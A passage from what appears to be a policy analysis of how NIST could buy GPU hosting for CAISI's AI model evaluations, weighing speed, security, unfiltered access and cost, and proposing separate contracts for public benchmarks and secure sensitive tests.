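| New models within days, and strict security controls | A new design may need new software, and the host has to review the change before installing it | Agree in advance on a quick review for routine updates |
| Capacity that grows quickly, and secure equipment in the United States | The host can't move sensitive requests to spare GPUs outside the protected area | Keep a small secure service and run public tests elsewhere |
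| Unfiltered access, and no retained data | Hosts often block suspicious requests or save them for review | Get written permission for CAISI's account to send them |
| A large selection, and typical prices | Few other customers share the cost of unpopular models | Pay by the hour for those models |

Hosts would probably find it hardest to provide speed, flexible capacity and security together at an ordinary price. The earlier estimate for running 285 long tasks at once was seven servers, or 56 GPUs. If a host kept these in a protected area and CAISI used them for three days in each of six evaluations, they would be busy for 18 days, about 5% of the year. If no other customers used the GPUs, the host would have to charge CAISI about 20 times its normal hourly price to earn as much as it would from GPUs in constant use.

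Other government customers could use the equipment in the meantime, which favors large cloud companies that already serve many agencies. But these companies may not be the first to offer a new Chinese model or the most willing to accept unfiltered requests about cyberattacks. A small host that specializes in open-weight models may add new ones sooner but lack a large enough secure area. NIST could easily receive good responses from both kinds of company without finding one that meets all ten requirements.

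NIST could avoid much of this conflict by splitting the purchase. An ordinary commercial host could run the public benchmarks, which make up most of CAISI's capability tests. CAISI could rent secure GPUs for PortBench, the hijacking tests and the private sets of harmful requests. The exploits that models write for public benchmarks might still need protection, as might the timing of a test before publication. Otherwise, few of the questions sent to the ordinary host would be secret, so NIST could drop the strictest security controls from that contract. More companies, including small ones, could then compete for it.
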